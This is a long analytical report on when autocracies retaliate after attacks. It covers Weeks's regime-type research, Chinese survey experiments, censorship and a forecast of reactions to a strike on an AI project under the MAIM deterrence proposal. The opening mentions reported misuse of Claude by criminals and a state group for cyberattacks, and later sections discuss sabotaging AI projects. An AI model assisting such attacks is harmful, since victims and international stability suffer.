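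The evidence about criminals and spies is stronger. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a cybercriminal had used its AI model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. In November it said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases, with the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Both accounts come from the company whose product was misused, but they suggest that a small team can now do the work of a much larger one, and later models are more capable.

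The attacks Radware counted were the same general kind that volunteers used in 2001. But Radware counted only traffic floods, so its figures would miss any volunteers who used AI to break into a network. The Stryker attack is not evidence about amateurs if Handala works for Iranian intelligence.

AI probably helps little when someone only runs a ready-made tool. It could be much more useful to a few committed volunteers trying to break into the networks of a hospital or a power company. Investigators often treat skill as a sign of state backing, so they could also become more likely to mistake AI-assisted volunteers for a state unit.

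## Personalist and collective leaders under pressure to retaliate

In an autocracy, the people best placed to remove a leader are usually other members of the regime, who can do so under a collective leadership but mostly can't under a personalist one. The political scientist Jessica Weeks built her account of autocracies on this difference. It seems to imply that a personalist leader is freer to leave an attack unanswered, though the same freedom might make him more reckless.

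### When colleagues can punish a leader

Weeks argues that an autocrat faces audience costs only if regime insiders can act together against him, they dislike his backing down, and the system is stable enough for foreigners to see that he could fall. She sees no reason to think autocratic elites dislike a failed bluff less than voters do, so in her account autocracies differ mainly in whether insiders can coordinate and whether foreigners can tell.

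Coordinating a leader's removal is hard because a plotter who moves alone may end up in prison. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a minister gains 4 from a successful removal, keeps 2 by staying quiet, and loses 10 if he moves and nobody follows. He will join a plot only if he puts its chance of success above about 86 percent. If the secret police answer to the whole leadership, a failed move might lose him only 1, and he will join if he puts the chance above 60 percent. But if he owes his career to the leader and would lose it under a successor, success may be worth less to him than staying quiet, in which case he will never join.

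The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev fell in 1964 because he did not control these incentives. The plotters secured the support of the KGB, the security service, before they acted, and he had no police of his own to warn him. Nearly all the top officials kept their posts afterward. Foreigners could also see his weakness. The Times of London had speculated about his job security both before and after the Cuban missile crisis. In North Korea, Kim Il Sung once purged 17 of the 26 members of his Politburo, and outsiders had no reason to think the survivors could threaten him.

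### The test on postwar disputes

Weeks tested the argument in 2008 on 1,582 disputes from 1946 to 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. She recorded whether the target made any military response. If the challenger's leader would suffer at home for backing down, the target should take the challenge more seriously and resist less often.

She sorted the challengers by regime type. She counted a regime as personalist if, for example, the leader controlled the security forces and high office depended on his favor. In dynastic monarchies, a ruling family shares power and can restrain the king. The estimates below allow for military power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

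| Challenger | Estimated chance that the target responds militarily |
|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 27% |
| Single-party regime | 27% |
| Dynastic monarchy | 27% |
| Mixed autocracy | 27% |
| Military regime | 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist regime | 48% |

When Weeks grouped all autocracies together, democracies met less resistance than autocracies did. This advantage disappeared when she separated autocracies by type, because it had come from the personalist and unstable regimes.

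The result is good evidence that autocracies differ, but weaker evidence about why. A dispute could begin with shooting rather than a threat, so a military response does not always mean that the target doubted a threat. Personalist rulers may also meet more resistance because they choose their disputes less wisely. Gibler and Hutchison (2011) argue that comparisons with democracies are biased if they ignore that democracies seldom have territorial disputes, the kind most likely to lead to war. Weeks controlled for the issue at stake, which partly answers this objection.

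Her categories also fit the present cases badly. Revolutionary Iran and post-Soviet Russia were unclassified in the data set she used, so she put both among the "mixed" autocracies. In the raw figures, the targets of mixed autocracies resisted least. Calling Putin's Russia personalist is therefore a later judgment about a different period.

### Civilians, officers and strongmen

A group that can punish its leader may punish him for fighting or for not fighting, depending on who its members are. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, argued that civilian insiders are more skeptical of force than the officers who dominate a military junta. She found that civilian regimes with strong elites started conflicts about as rarely as democracies. Juntas were more aggressive, and so were personalist leaders, whether civilian or military.

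Argentina's junta shows that a group of officers can hold its leader to account and still take a reckless gamble. Its members removed three of their own leaders between 1976 and 1983, including Leopoldo Galtieri, who fell within days of losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982.

Perry (2021), in *Credible Autocracies*, noted how little scholars agree on what makes some autocracies more peaceful. He found that pairs of party-dominated autocracies clash about as often as pairs of democracies, which fits Weeks's finding, but he traced this to institutional causes deeper than audience costs.

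### Two opposite predictions

All of this research concerns states that start disputes. For a state that has just been attacked, the earlier condition for retaliation applies (V + D > C). The type of leadership can affect both D, the domestic harm from restraint, and the leader's estimate of C, the harm from the enemy's response.

Suppose retaliating for an attack is worth V = 2 but would bring losses of C = 7. In a collective leadership, rivals ready to call the leader soft might raise D, the domestic penalty for restraint, to 4. V + D is then 6, which is less than C, so he holds back, provided someone has told him the true value of C. A personalist leader might face a D of only 1, which makes restraint much easier. But if his advisers are afraid to contradict him and he believes C is 2.5, he will strike, because V + D is 3.

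A collective leadership can also make a bad decision if its members compete to look toughest. D might then rise to 6, and the group will retaliate even though everyone knows the harm this will do. Predicting the decision therefore requires knowing both the type of regime and whether the leader's colleagues are more likely to warn him or to try to look tougher than he does.

### Jiang, Putin and the Khameneis

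Jiang Zemin's leadership in 1999 was the most clearly collective of the three. His colleagues' suspicion that he was soft delayed the settlement, but they are not known to have decided on any military reply. That fits Weeks's view of civilian elites, since only two generals sat on the Politburo. The joint decision also protected Jiang, because colleagues who had agreed to a mild response could not easily blame him for it later. However, China's weakness would probably have ruled out a military reply under almost any kind of leadership.

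Putin had far less to fear from his colleagues. Three days before invading Ukraine in 2022, he questioned his security council on television about recognizing two separatist regions and rebuked his foreign intelligence chief for hesitating. Officials who saw this were unlikely to tell him that the war would go badly. When Yevgeny Prigozhin marched on Moscow the next year, no senior official openly joined him, as one would expect where acting alone against the leader is so dangerous.

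Yet Putin's replies to Ukrainian attacks support both predictions. In October 2022 he bombarded Ukraine's cities after the first Kerch Bridge explosion, although no elite rival could have made him do it. In June 2025 he ignored the nationalists who wanted a nuclear strike after the attack on Russian bombers. Being hard to remove let him refuse the most dangerous demand, but it did not make him gentle, because it mostly gave his own preferences more weight.

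Iran looks like a natural experiment because within a year it moved from one man's rule to something closer to group rule, then back toward one man. Sources disagree about how much power Ali Khamenei had. RFE/RL's *The Islamic Republic 3.0* describes power as centralized in his hands for decades, whereas H-Diplo/ISSF (2016), a scholarly roundtable on Weeks's regime types, considered Iran as a possible "machine", her term for a civilian regime whose elites constrain the leader. Either way, he had enough authority in 2020 and 2025 to present limited missile attacks as sufficient revenge.

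After his death, a circle of officials dominated by the Revolutionary Guards took over much of the decision-making. Mojtaba Khamenei mostly endorsed what the others had agreed, according to a Reuters report relayed in i24NEWS's *IRGC consolidates decision-making power while new supreme leader takes back seat*. A Pakistani official familiar with the peace talks complained that Iran sometimes took two or three days to reply. RFE/RL notes that US intelligence believed the new leader played a prominent part in war strategy, so the group may have been less independent of him than it looked.

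The group both resisted compromise and showed restraint. Generals opposed concessions that President Masoud Pezeshkian and his foreign minister were willing to discuss, and two Iranian sources told Reuters that the choice was now between a hard line and a harder one. But the group accepted a ceasefire in April, and the Guards reportedly wanted to avoid a return to full-scale war. According to the Middle East Institute, the division is over how much to compromise, how fast, and how to keep a deal from looking like surrender. The outbidding is therefore limited to the terms of restraint.

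The change of leadership cannot explain Iran's wide retaliation in February 2026, which began before any new group had formed. Sharifi reports in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War* that by August Mojtaba Khamenei was making his own appointments, including six in the military within 48 hours. Azizi sees Mohsen Rezaei's promotion that month as part of the same consolidation of power, and as a gain for hard-liners close to the new leader. So far, Iran's policy has not softened as Khamenei has grown stronger.

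### What changed under Xi

China was a standard example of a constrained autocracy when scholars built these theories. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco treated it that way, but their data end in 2007, five years before Xi Jinping took power. In 2016, H-Diplo/ISSF used Weeks's work to offer the hopeful suggestion that the United States and China were unlikely to fight in the coming years. China has since moved closer to the personalist type.

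Xi has led both the party and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, since 2012. China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, and in 2022 he began a third term as party leader with allies in the top posts. He has also removed generals he had promoted. Of the commission's seven members in late 2022, all but Xi and one general had been dismissed or put under investigation by the end of January 2026. The party still has the formal power to replace him, but officials who wanted to do so would first have to identify one another.

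### The case that Xi has more room than Jiang

Jiang had to worry about colleagues who thought he was soft, but Xi has no visible rival who could use a mild response to challenge him for power. Xi has also survived several episodes that might have tested him.

In June 2020 Chinese and Indian troops fought hand to hand on their disputed border, and 20 Indian soldiers died. China said nothing about its own dead for eight months, then named four. A Chinese court jailed a blogger who had suggested more had died. Xi's government could keep a deadly clash with a foreign army from leading to public demands for revenge, at least when it happened in a remote place with few witnesses.

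US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 is closer to a test of audience costs. Xi had warned President Joe Biden by telephone that those who play with fire get burned, and a prominent nationalist commentator had suggested shooting at her plane if warnings failed. She landed safely. China fired missiles into the surrounding waters and held large exercises, which disappointed some Chinese internet users who had expected more. Two months later Xi got his third term. His warning was vague enough that the exercises could count as carrying it out, and nobody had attacked China. Still, the episode suggests that he can disappoint nationalists without losing office.

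### The case that he has less

Jiang Zemin could share the blame for a humiliation with Premier Zhu Rongji and the rest of the Politburo. Xi Jinping has put himself at the center of every important decision, so more of the blame would fall on him personally.

Xi might also be less likely than Jiang was to lose power but have much more to lose, so their expected losses could be equal. For example, on a hypothetical scale, a 10 percent chance of losing 20 units for Jiang and a 2 percent chance of losing 100 for Xi both give an expected loss of 2. Jiang retired peacefully under a shared understanding about succession. Xi has less reason to count on a safe retirement because he has named no successor and has imprisoned many powerful people.

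Xi also raised expectations at the party's centenary in 2021, when he said that foreigners who tried to bully China would crack their heads on a "great wall of steel". In the official English version, they would only be on a collision course with it. China has spent more than two decades growing stronger, so Jiang's advice to answer an attack by building up the country would sound like an excuse coming from Xi.

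The quality of Xi's information may matter more than any of this. Officers who have watched colleagues disappear have good reason to hide problems from him. Xi promoted men to run the missile forces and the Defense Ministry, and the party later expelled them for corruption, which suggests that officers were already hiding problems. American officials also came to believe that China's leaders had not known about the balloon over Montana in 2023. If subordinates overstate the readiness of Chinese forces, Xi will underestimate C. After an attack, the officials who failed to prevent it might play down the damage, which would favor restraint, or exaggerate the enemy's strength and malice to excuse themselves.

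Xi probably faces less pressure from colleagues than Jiang did and has better tools for managing the public, so restraint is politically easier for him. That doesn't make restraint more likely, because Xi has weapons that Jiang lacked, so retaliating may look more useful to him (a higher V), and fewer people would dare to tell him that it was a bad idea.

### Too few cases, too many changes

Comparing Jiang Zemin's response to the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with Xi Jinping's response to a similar attack would not isolate the effect of concentrated power. Between 1999 and the 2020s, power in Beijing became more concentrated, but China also acquired a modern navy and precise missiles, its economy grew enormously, and social media made foreign humiliations visible within minutes. If Xi retaliated where Jiang had not, any of these changes could be the reason. If he held back,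 the reason could be his personal authority or China's larger stake in world trade.

Comparing countries does not solve the problem, because their situations differed too much. Jiang faced a superpower that apologized at once, Putin was fighting a weaker neighbor, and Iran changed leaders because its enemies had killed the old one. Weeks's statistics cover enough cases, but they measure how targets respond to a challenge, and they end in 1999, before Putin became president or the Guards ran Iran. A better study would need many attacks on autocracies of both types. It would have to include secret attacks that leaders chose to ignore, since restraint was easiest in those cases, although they are also the hardest to find.

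## Measuring public pressure under censorship

Autocracies have suffered too few comparable attacks for past cases to show how much pressure their leaders feel. A foreign government would have to estimate D, the damage a leader expects at home from restraint, using polls, online posts, protests and speeches inside the country. Censors, police and propagandists interfere with all of these. Even a perfect poll would capture only part of D, because D depends on what the leader expects.

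### What Chinese respondents punish

*Public Opinion, International Reputation, and Audience Cost in an Authoritarian Regime* (Li and Chen 2018) repeats Tomz's U.S. experiment on empty threats with respondents in China. The version published in 2020 keeps the same sample and main conclusion. Li and Chen surveyed 5,375 adults in three waves. In February and October 2014, 3,261 people read about a country that invades its neighbor. Li and Chen randomly told them either that China had stayed out, or that it had threatened, displayed or used force and then backed down.

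The table shows how much disapproval rose, in percentage points, compared with staying out.

| What the government did before backing down | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened force | 12 | 16 |
| Displayed force | 7.5 | 16 |
| Used force without casualties | 6.8 | 23 |
| Used force and took casualties | 13 | 32 |

Chinese respondents punished an empty threat almost as much as Americans did, but they were much more forgiving of a government that had moved its forces before backing down. Li and Chen suggest that people gave the government credit for showing its strength. The estimates are fairly rough. The penalty for an empty threat was 14 points in October but only 5.6 in February, when the sample was too small to rule out chance.

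In the United States, the extra disapproval came mostly from people who would otherwise have approved. In China, it came mostly from people who would otherwise have been neutral, and the fall in approval was small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps the government's supporters forgive it, or some people tell pollsters they approve no matter what it does.

In May 2015 Li and Chen tested a more realistic scenario, about a UN peacekeeping mission, on another 2,114 people. Disapproval was 7.3 points higher when China promised troops but sent none than when it never joined the mission, and 10 points higher when it sent troops but withdrew them midway. Among those who disapproved of backing down and explained why, about six in ten mentioned China's international reputation.

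Chinese Communist Party members punished backing down less than other people, by 6.3 points compared with 11. Similarly, a survey experiment in Russia found that opponents of the government reacted more strongly to backing down than its supporters. Supporters and party members may just have more reason to hide their disapproval. A leader may not mind disappointing opponents, but they are also the people most likely to turn a nationalist protest against him. Ordinary party members are also a poor stand-in for the elite, since by Susan Shirk's count fewer than 500 people choose China's leaders.

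When Li and Chen asked people what they would do if they were dissatisfied with a foreign policy, 40 percent said they would do nothing, 17 percent said they would complain on social media and 2 percent said they would protest. Two percent of Chinese adults is more than 20 million people, but telling a survey that you would protest is much less risky than protesting. The respondents came from an online panel and were younger, more urban and better educated than the country as a whole.

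### Provocations and excuses

Experiments on provocation fit an attacked state's situation better than experiments on empty threats do. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports two survey experiments in China and a comparison of opinion before and after American naval patrols in the South China Sea. When people saw an incident as a provocation, they disapproved more of a government that failed to act tough.

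Some of the provocations were real. Weiss, in *Public Opinion and Escalation in the East and South China Sea*, reports that disapproval rose when she and her colleagues reminded internet users of American B-52s crossing China's air defense zone, or of the surveillance flights that led to the EP-3 collision. They were also polling when the US Navy sailed through the South China Sea on October 27, 2015, and January 30, 2016, and approval dipped both times. Other news could have contributed to the dips, but respondents were judging their own government after a real event.

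Tough talk can help a leader even if no action follows. In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019), Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more of inaction when it followed an explicit threat to use force, but approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing. The paper's two surveys ran between October 2015 and March 2016, according to Good Authority's *Here’s what China’s people really think about the South China Sea*. A foreign government should therefore worry more about a threat that names an act and a deadline than about a vague warning of grave consequences.

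Approval also rose when the government justified present restraint by pointing to future success, which is roughly what Jiang Zemin did in May 1999. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, tested other justifications in a 2015 survey about an imaginary conflict with Japan. Four of them made concessions more popular:

- promising economic sanctions instead of force
- appealing to China's identity as a peaceful country
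- citing the cost of conflict to China's development
- accepting UN mediation

Giving way to American military threats was the exception. Quek and Johnston warn that such threats may make the Chinese public more hostile and a crisis harder to calm. An attacker that adds a public ultimatum could therefore make the excuse its target was about to use less effective.

Survey respondents hear a government's excuse for not retaliating only once, and nobody mocks it. In a real crisis, nationalists would mock it within minutes, though Chinese censors could delete the mockery. Censorship may therefore make an excuse work better in China than in a country with a free press.

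### What people hide from pollsters

Preference falsification means expressing a view one does not hold, in public or to a pollster, out of fear or conformity. The economist Timur Kuran used the idea to explain why the Eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone. Many people had hidden their opposition and did not know how many others had done the same.

In a crisis, respondents who hide their real views could bias a poll in either direction. People who dread war may pretend to want revenge because it sounds patriotic, while people furious at the government's weakness may pretend to be satisfied because criticism is dangerous. According to an essay in China Leadership Monitor, respondents may also treat a survey as a test with right answers, as they did in political education at school. Still, 41 percent of Li and Chen's respondents in 2014 disapproved of the government's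 actions in the story, so many people will criticize the government at least hypothetically.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. If fear hides the same amount of disapproval in both groups, the difference between them is still accurate. But if people become more afraid to answer honestly when the government has embarrassed itself, the experiment will underestimate the penalty.

A list experiment lets people admit to a view without revealing it individually. Researchers show a control group four harmless statements and ask how many they agree with, but not which ones. Another group sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "The government should have hit back harder." Suppose the control group agrees with 2.0 statements on average and the other group with 2.6. Everyone who agrees with the sensitive statement adds one to their count, so the estimated share who agree is:

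**2.6 − 2.0 = 0.6, or 60 percent**

If only 35 percent agreed when asked directly, about 25 percent would seem to be hiding their view.

The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement does not change how they answer the other four. Someone who agrees with all five statements reveals their view of the sensitive one by answering "five", so researchers choose the harmless statements so that few people will agree with all four. The method is also very imprecise. With 1,000 people in each group and a typical spread of answers (a standard deviation of 1), the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 2 for asking all 2,000 directly. With 200 in each group it is about 20 points, which makes a quick poll during a crisis close to useless.

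List experiments in China suggest that many people overstate their support for the regime when asked directly. *Self-censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg, 2019) found that support was about 25 percentage points lower in list experiments than in direct answers. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Steven Schick, 2024) found support above 90 percent with direct questions and between 50 and 70 percent with list experiments.

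Some of that gap may be an artifact of the method. Timothy Frye and colleagues (2023) used list experiments to measure Vladimir Putin's popularity in Russia, and their placebo lists showed that the method can underestimate agreement even when nobody has a reason to lie. The Chinese studies also measured support for the regime rather than for retaliation, and people who hide their dislike of the party may or may not want revenge on a foreign attacker.

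### Who posts, and what censors delete

Angry posts are quick to collect, but the people who write them are self-selected and may not represent the public. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 internet users, 100 want war and each post ten times, while only 90 of the other 900 post, once each. About 92 percent of the posts then call for war, although 90 percent of the users do not want it. Forwarding widens this gap. Among people who disapproved of the government's conduct in Li and Chen's February 2014 survey, 23 percent said they would write comments online, while 52 percent said they would forward other people's posts. Russia's milbloggers are also self-selected.

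Surveys find a more flexible public. The Diplomat's *A Glimpse Into Chinese Nationalism* (2014) describes a survey on China's maritime disputes in which over 57 percent of respondents accepted seeking a compromise and over 61 percent accepted UN arbitration. Forty-one percent thought sending troops would be acceptable in a crisis over the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. That is a large minority, but accepting the use of troops as an option is very different from punishing a leader who does not send them.

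Some posts that look spontaneous may be coordinated. During a public consultation on a Chinese law, videos about defending national sentiment flooded Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. *Political Persuasion in the Information Age* (2026) notes that many of them seemed independent but used very similar language.

Online anger can still affect a crisis. In *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, Chubb (2026) argues that a wave of online anger in 2012 helped China deter the Philippines from resisting its seizure of Scarborough Shoal, a reef in the South China Sea. He says the anger drew attention to China's threats, while the government's visible management of that anger reassured foreigners that China would hold back if they did.

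Deleted posts are also evidence, though mostly of what officials fear. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found in 2013 that Chinese censors tolerated even harsh criticism of leaders but removed posts that could bring people together for collective action. Jessica Chen Weiss told The Diplomat that an online petition against American arms sales to Taiwan disappeared in 2010, shortly after users called for street protests. The government also opposed the arms sales, so it had little reason to object to the petition's view.

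A burst of deletions after an attack could mean that leaders fear a crowd, or that they want quiet so they can negotiate. The pattern of deletions helps a little to distinguish the two. If censors remove calls to gather but leave calls for revenge, they probably fear mobilization. If they remove both, a settlement looks more likely, although an overcautious platform might do the same without orders. Censorship rules have also tightened since 2013.

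### Permits, newspapers and a model of dissent

Weiss treats a government's decision to permit or prevent protests as a signal of its intentions, but foreigners who watch only Beijing can easily misread it. She warns in The Diplomat that the authorities are especially vigilant in Beijing and Shanghai, where protests may be scripted or absent. A lack of protest there is therefore weak evidence that the public isn't angry. In May 2014, rioters in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers during a dispute over an oil rig. Chinese media covered the riots with restraint, and Weiss suspects that officials shut down calls for protest. China already controlled the nearby Paracel Islands, so it had little need to show resolve.

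Chung (2025) studied how 116 Chinese newspapers covered the country's World Trade Organization disputes. He found that the government suppressed complaints from neutral countries, which might make readers wonder whether China had broken the rules, but allowed some coverage of provocative complaints from hostile countries. Readers therefore see a selection of foreign complaints that is likely to make them defensive.

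Hostile coverage is also normal. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* analyzed more than 800,000 posts by state-affiliated media on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and found that attacks on foreign rivals were consistently common. Only a change from the usual level is informative, and even a change may be hard to interpret. *Authoritarian propaganda campaigns on foreign affairs* lists four reasons a government might play up a crisis: to mobilize people, threaten the enemy, divert attention or pacify the public.

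Freer reporting is no easier to interpret. *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs* (Krosin and Shaver, 2024) models an autocrat who permits honest coverage because she wants protests. Citizens do not know whether she cares a great deal or only a little about a dispute. She decides in advance how often the media will report that she cares a great deal when she does not. Citizens know this rate and protest only if the news convinces them. Larger protests make the enemy more likely to back down, but they are also more likely to turn on the regime.

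When the media report that she cares a great deal, the share of citizens who protest is

**z = [(φ − λ) / (φ + (1 − φ)b) − q] / (1 − q)**

or zero if this is negative. Here φ is the citizens' initial estimate of the chance that she cares a great deal, λ is the cost of following the news, b is the rate of exaggeration, and q is the reluctance to protest of the most willing citizen. In one of their illustrations φ = 0.5, λ = 0.1 and q = 0.6. The enemy backs down with probability √z, and the protest turns on the regime with probability z². Those values give:

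| Exaggeration (b) | Citizens who protest | Enemy backs down | Protest turns on the regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 71% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 41% | 3% |
| One-third or more | None | 0% | 0% |

In the model, an autocrat who wants large protests has to keep her media believable, while one who fears protests can slant the news until people stop following it. If the model is right, leaders may allow dissent in the press during a crisis on purpose, not because censors have lost control, and constant propaganda may mean that leaders want people to stay at home. The model also implies that an autocrat who expects to win a war will slant the news more, because she has less use for protests.

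Krosin and Shaver have not tested their argument on data, and the assumption that citizens know exactly how biased their news is seems too strong. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade fits the argument poorly, because Chinese media withheld the American apologies for three days and crowds protested anyway. However, most students were also getting some Western news.

### Combining the evidence in a crisis

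An outside government could reduce some of these errors by checking each kind of evidence against the others:

1. **Establish what is normal before a crisis.** Record the usual amount of hostile coverage and deletion, and follow regular polls. The Star's *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war* (2026) reports on a twice-yearly survey, most recently of 2,506 mainland adults.
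2. **Save posts from the first hours.** They show what people said before they heard the official version and before censors deleted anything. In 1999 Beijing students were calling for protests before the noon broadcast.
3. **Compare cities and kinds of deletion.** Look beyond Beijing and Shanghai, and count calls to gather separately from calls for revenge.
4. **Read official speeches in the original language.** Separate explicit threats from bluster, and watch for excuses such as development, peace or future strength, which suggest that leaders are preparing the public for restraint.
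5. **Ask what the leaders are giving up.** Crowds that could turn on them, or a canceled negotiation they wanted, are better evidence of pressure than angry editorials.

Analysts also introduce errors. *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation* (Chubb 2024) surveyed 799 experts in the Indo-Pacific region, the United States and Britain about a hypothetical crisis. While the governments were handling the crisis privately, the American experts were the most confident that China would back down. After learning of Chinese public anger, the American, British and Australian experts were more likely than the others to raise their estimates of China's resolve. Chinese publicity also moved experts more toward approving a military response than toward caution. A government could thus correctly conclude that China's leaders are under pressure and respond in a way that adds to that pressure.

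None of these steps can reveal what a few senior officials say to one another, and in an autocracy their opinions may make up most of D. These officials may hide their views from the leader as carefully as citizens hide theirs from pollsters, so he may not know D either. Once a government learns which signs foreigners watch, it can also fake the easier ones, such as angry editorials.

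## How a publicized strike on an AI project would play in China and the United States

No government is known to have openly attacked another state's AI project to stop it, so any forecast of how the public would react to an AI strike has to draw on attacks on embassies, drones and centrifuges. An AI strike here means a deliberate physical or cyber attack to stop or delay such a project. The public's reaction matters because a well-known proposal for preventing a reckless race to advanced AI depends on the threat of these strikes.

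### A threat that works only if someone backs down

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025. They argue that a state about to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities, would threaten its rivals' survival, and that the rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then with missiles if necessary. They expect this threat to deter any state from racing ahead alone.

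Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims, assuming that the United States is ahead:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence (about 70 percent likely).
2. China then sabotages American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. The United States gives way rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

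Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

Whether the United States backs down depends partly on its domestic politics. Delaney thinks the American public would care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, but he warns that submitting may look weak and that hawks may win the argument. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, add that opponents could portray negotiating under threat as giving in to blackmail, but that antiwar feeling could also push a president to settle. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists domestic political pressure among the reasons leaders might take risks that seem irrational to outsiders.

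*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM published by AI Frontiers, argues that states would have no difficulty justifying sabotage to their own publics once a rival's project threatened their survival. That may be true, but a government can't justify an attack to its public without admitting to it. The admission would make it much harder for the target's leaders to call the attack an accident or leave it unanswered.

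Delaney also mentions that the United States could slow its AI development and save face by citing its own safety concerns. This explanation would be more believable before an attack than after one.

### A Washington report and a Beijing editorial

In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report considers how artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans at a wide variety of tasks, would affect competition between the United States and China. It recommends that US officials rehearse how, and at what point, they might act against a Chinese AGI project, prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, and create diplomatic channels with China on AI. None of the nine recommendations in its summary calls for a strike.

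TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes Stokes on the use of force. He discusses sabotage by physical infiltration or cyberattack, and thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He calls missiles and bombs the "final option", the most dangerous and the most likely to lead to escalation. The headline makes his discussion sound like a recommendation to bomb China. More people will have seen such headlines than read the report, and public anger depends on the version people hear.

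Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party's People's Daily, replied in an editorial that talk of using armed force against civilian infrastructure was "indistinguishable from terrorism". The editorial pointed out that both countries have nuclear weapons, stressed CNAS's ties to the US government, and called for international cooperation on AI. It also said that China "will not let this fantasy succeed", without saying how. Under Weiss and Dafoe's distinction, that statement is bluster rather than an explicit threat, so it would not commit China's leaders to any particular response.

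The editorial is good evidence that the party press would probably describe a real strike as terrorism against civilians by a country determined to hold China back. It does not reliably show Chinese public opinion, because party editors chose the words and the English text was mainly for foreigners. The story also circulated in Chinese. Sina carried an article by the news site Guancha under a headline that called the proposal "reckless in the extreme". Censors evidently allowed people to read about it, but that does not show how readers felt.

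### Pride in chips and models

Chinese people have shown pride in domestic technology when it seemed to overcome American restrictions. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China, and internet users made mock advertisements presenting her as the phone's brand ambassador. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI model that rivaled American ones, and a prominent video game producer called it an achievement that could affect the nation's destiny. A month later DeepSeek's founder attended a meeting of leading entrepreneurs with Xi Jinping. These examples come from enthusiastic internet users, business figures and the government, so they don't show how widely the public shared this pride.

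Chinese pride in AI is mostly in the country's companies and chips, rather than in a race to superintelligence. Chan (2026) told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers want to make use of AI, from chips to applications, and are not aiming for AGI. CNAS found that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. If the United States bombed a data center and said it was preventing AGI, many Chinese people would probably see that reason as a pretext for attacking their economy. An attack on a chip factory or a famous company's laboratory would provoke more emotion than one on an anonymous data center.

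Many Americans object to data centers in their own communities. Fortune (2026) contrasts this hostility with the view of David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, who calls data a "strategic asset" because data infrastructure will connect the Pentagon's weapons. A foreign attack would make his argument much more persuasive.

Surveys about other events, such as train derailments and foreign wars, are only a rough guide to how much anger the bombing of an AI laboratory would cause.

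### What would raise or lower the pressure

The earlier cases suggest seven circumstances that would affect D, the domestic cost of restraint, after an AI strike:

| Circumstance | More pressure | Less pressure | Related case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Many, with names and photographs | None | The American killed near Kirkuk, 2019 |
| Location | Home soil | A company's site abroad | Gulf data centers, 2026 |
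| Visible damage | A fire that residents film | Corrupted files | The balloon over Montana, 2023 |
| Attribution | The attacker admits it | The evidence is disputed | Israel's silence about Syria's reactor, 2007 |
| Who discloses it | The attacker or the press | The victim's government, when it chooses | Natanz, 2020 and 2021 |
| Civilian services | Hospitals or banks lose their systems | Only AI training stops | The Stryker cyberattack, 2026 |
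| National symbol | A famous laboratory or chip factory | An anonymous server building | The Kerch Bridge, 2022 |

Deaths probably matter most. If nobody dies, disclosure and location matter more, because a government can call a fire at a remote site an accident only if nobody contradicts it.

The forecasts below are inferences from these cases. They assume that China and the United States are at peace when one attacks a site on the other's home soil, and that investigators correctly identify the attacker. During a war over Taiwan, a strike on an AI project might be one attack among many, as the data center attacks were in the Gulf.

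### Malware found months later

Suppose engineers at a Chinese laboratory discover that American malware has been spoiling their training runs for months. The government would probably keep quiet while it investigated, then publicly accuse the United States if that seemed useful. In April 2025, police in Harbin announced that they were seeking three alleged American intelligence agents over cyberattacks on the Asian Winter Games. Security officials would probably also demand a search for insiders and the removal of foreign chips and software. Xi could avoid open retaliation by saying that engineers had contained the damage, publishing more wanted notices, or secretly retaliating with malware.

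The US government would have less control over disclosure than China's because a private company would probably find the malware. Since December 2023, publicly traded companies have generally had to report a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, although the attorney general can allow a delay for national security. Members of Congress would demand sanctions and blame the company for poor security. After the SolarWinds hack, the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats and imposed sanctions. It would probably respond to China similarly, perhaps adding a secret cyberattack.

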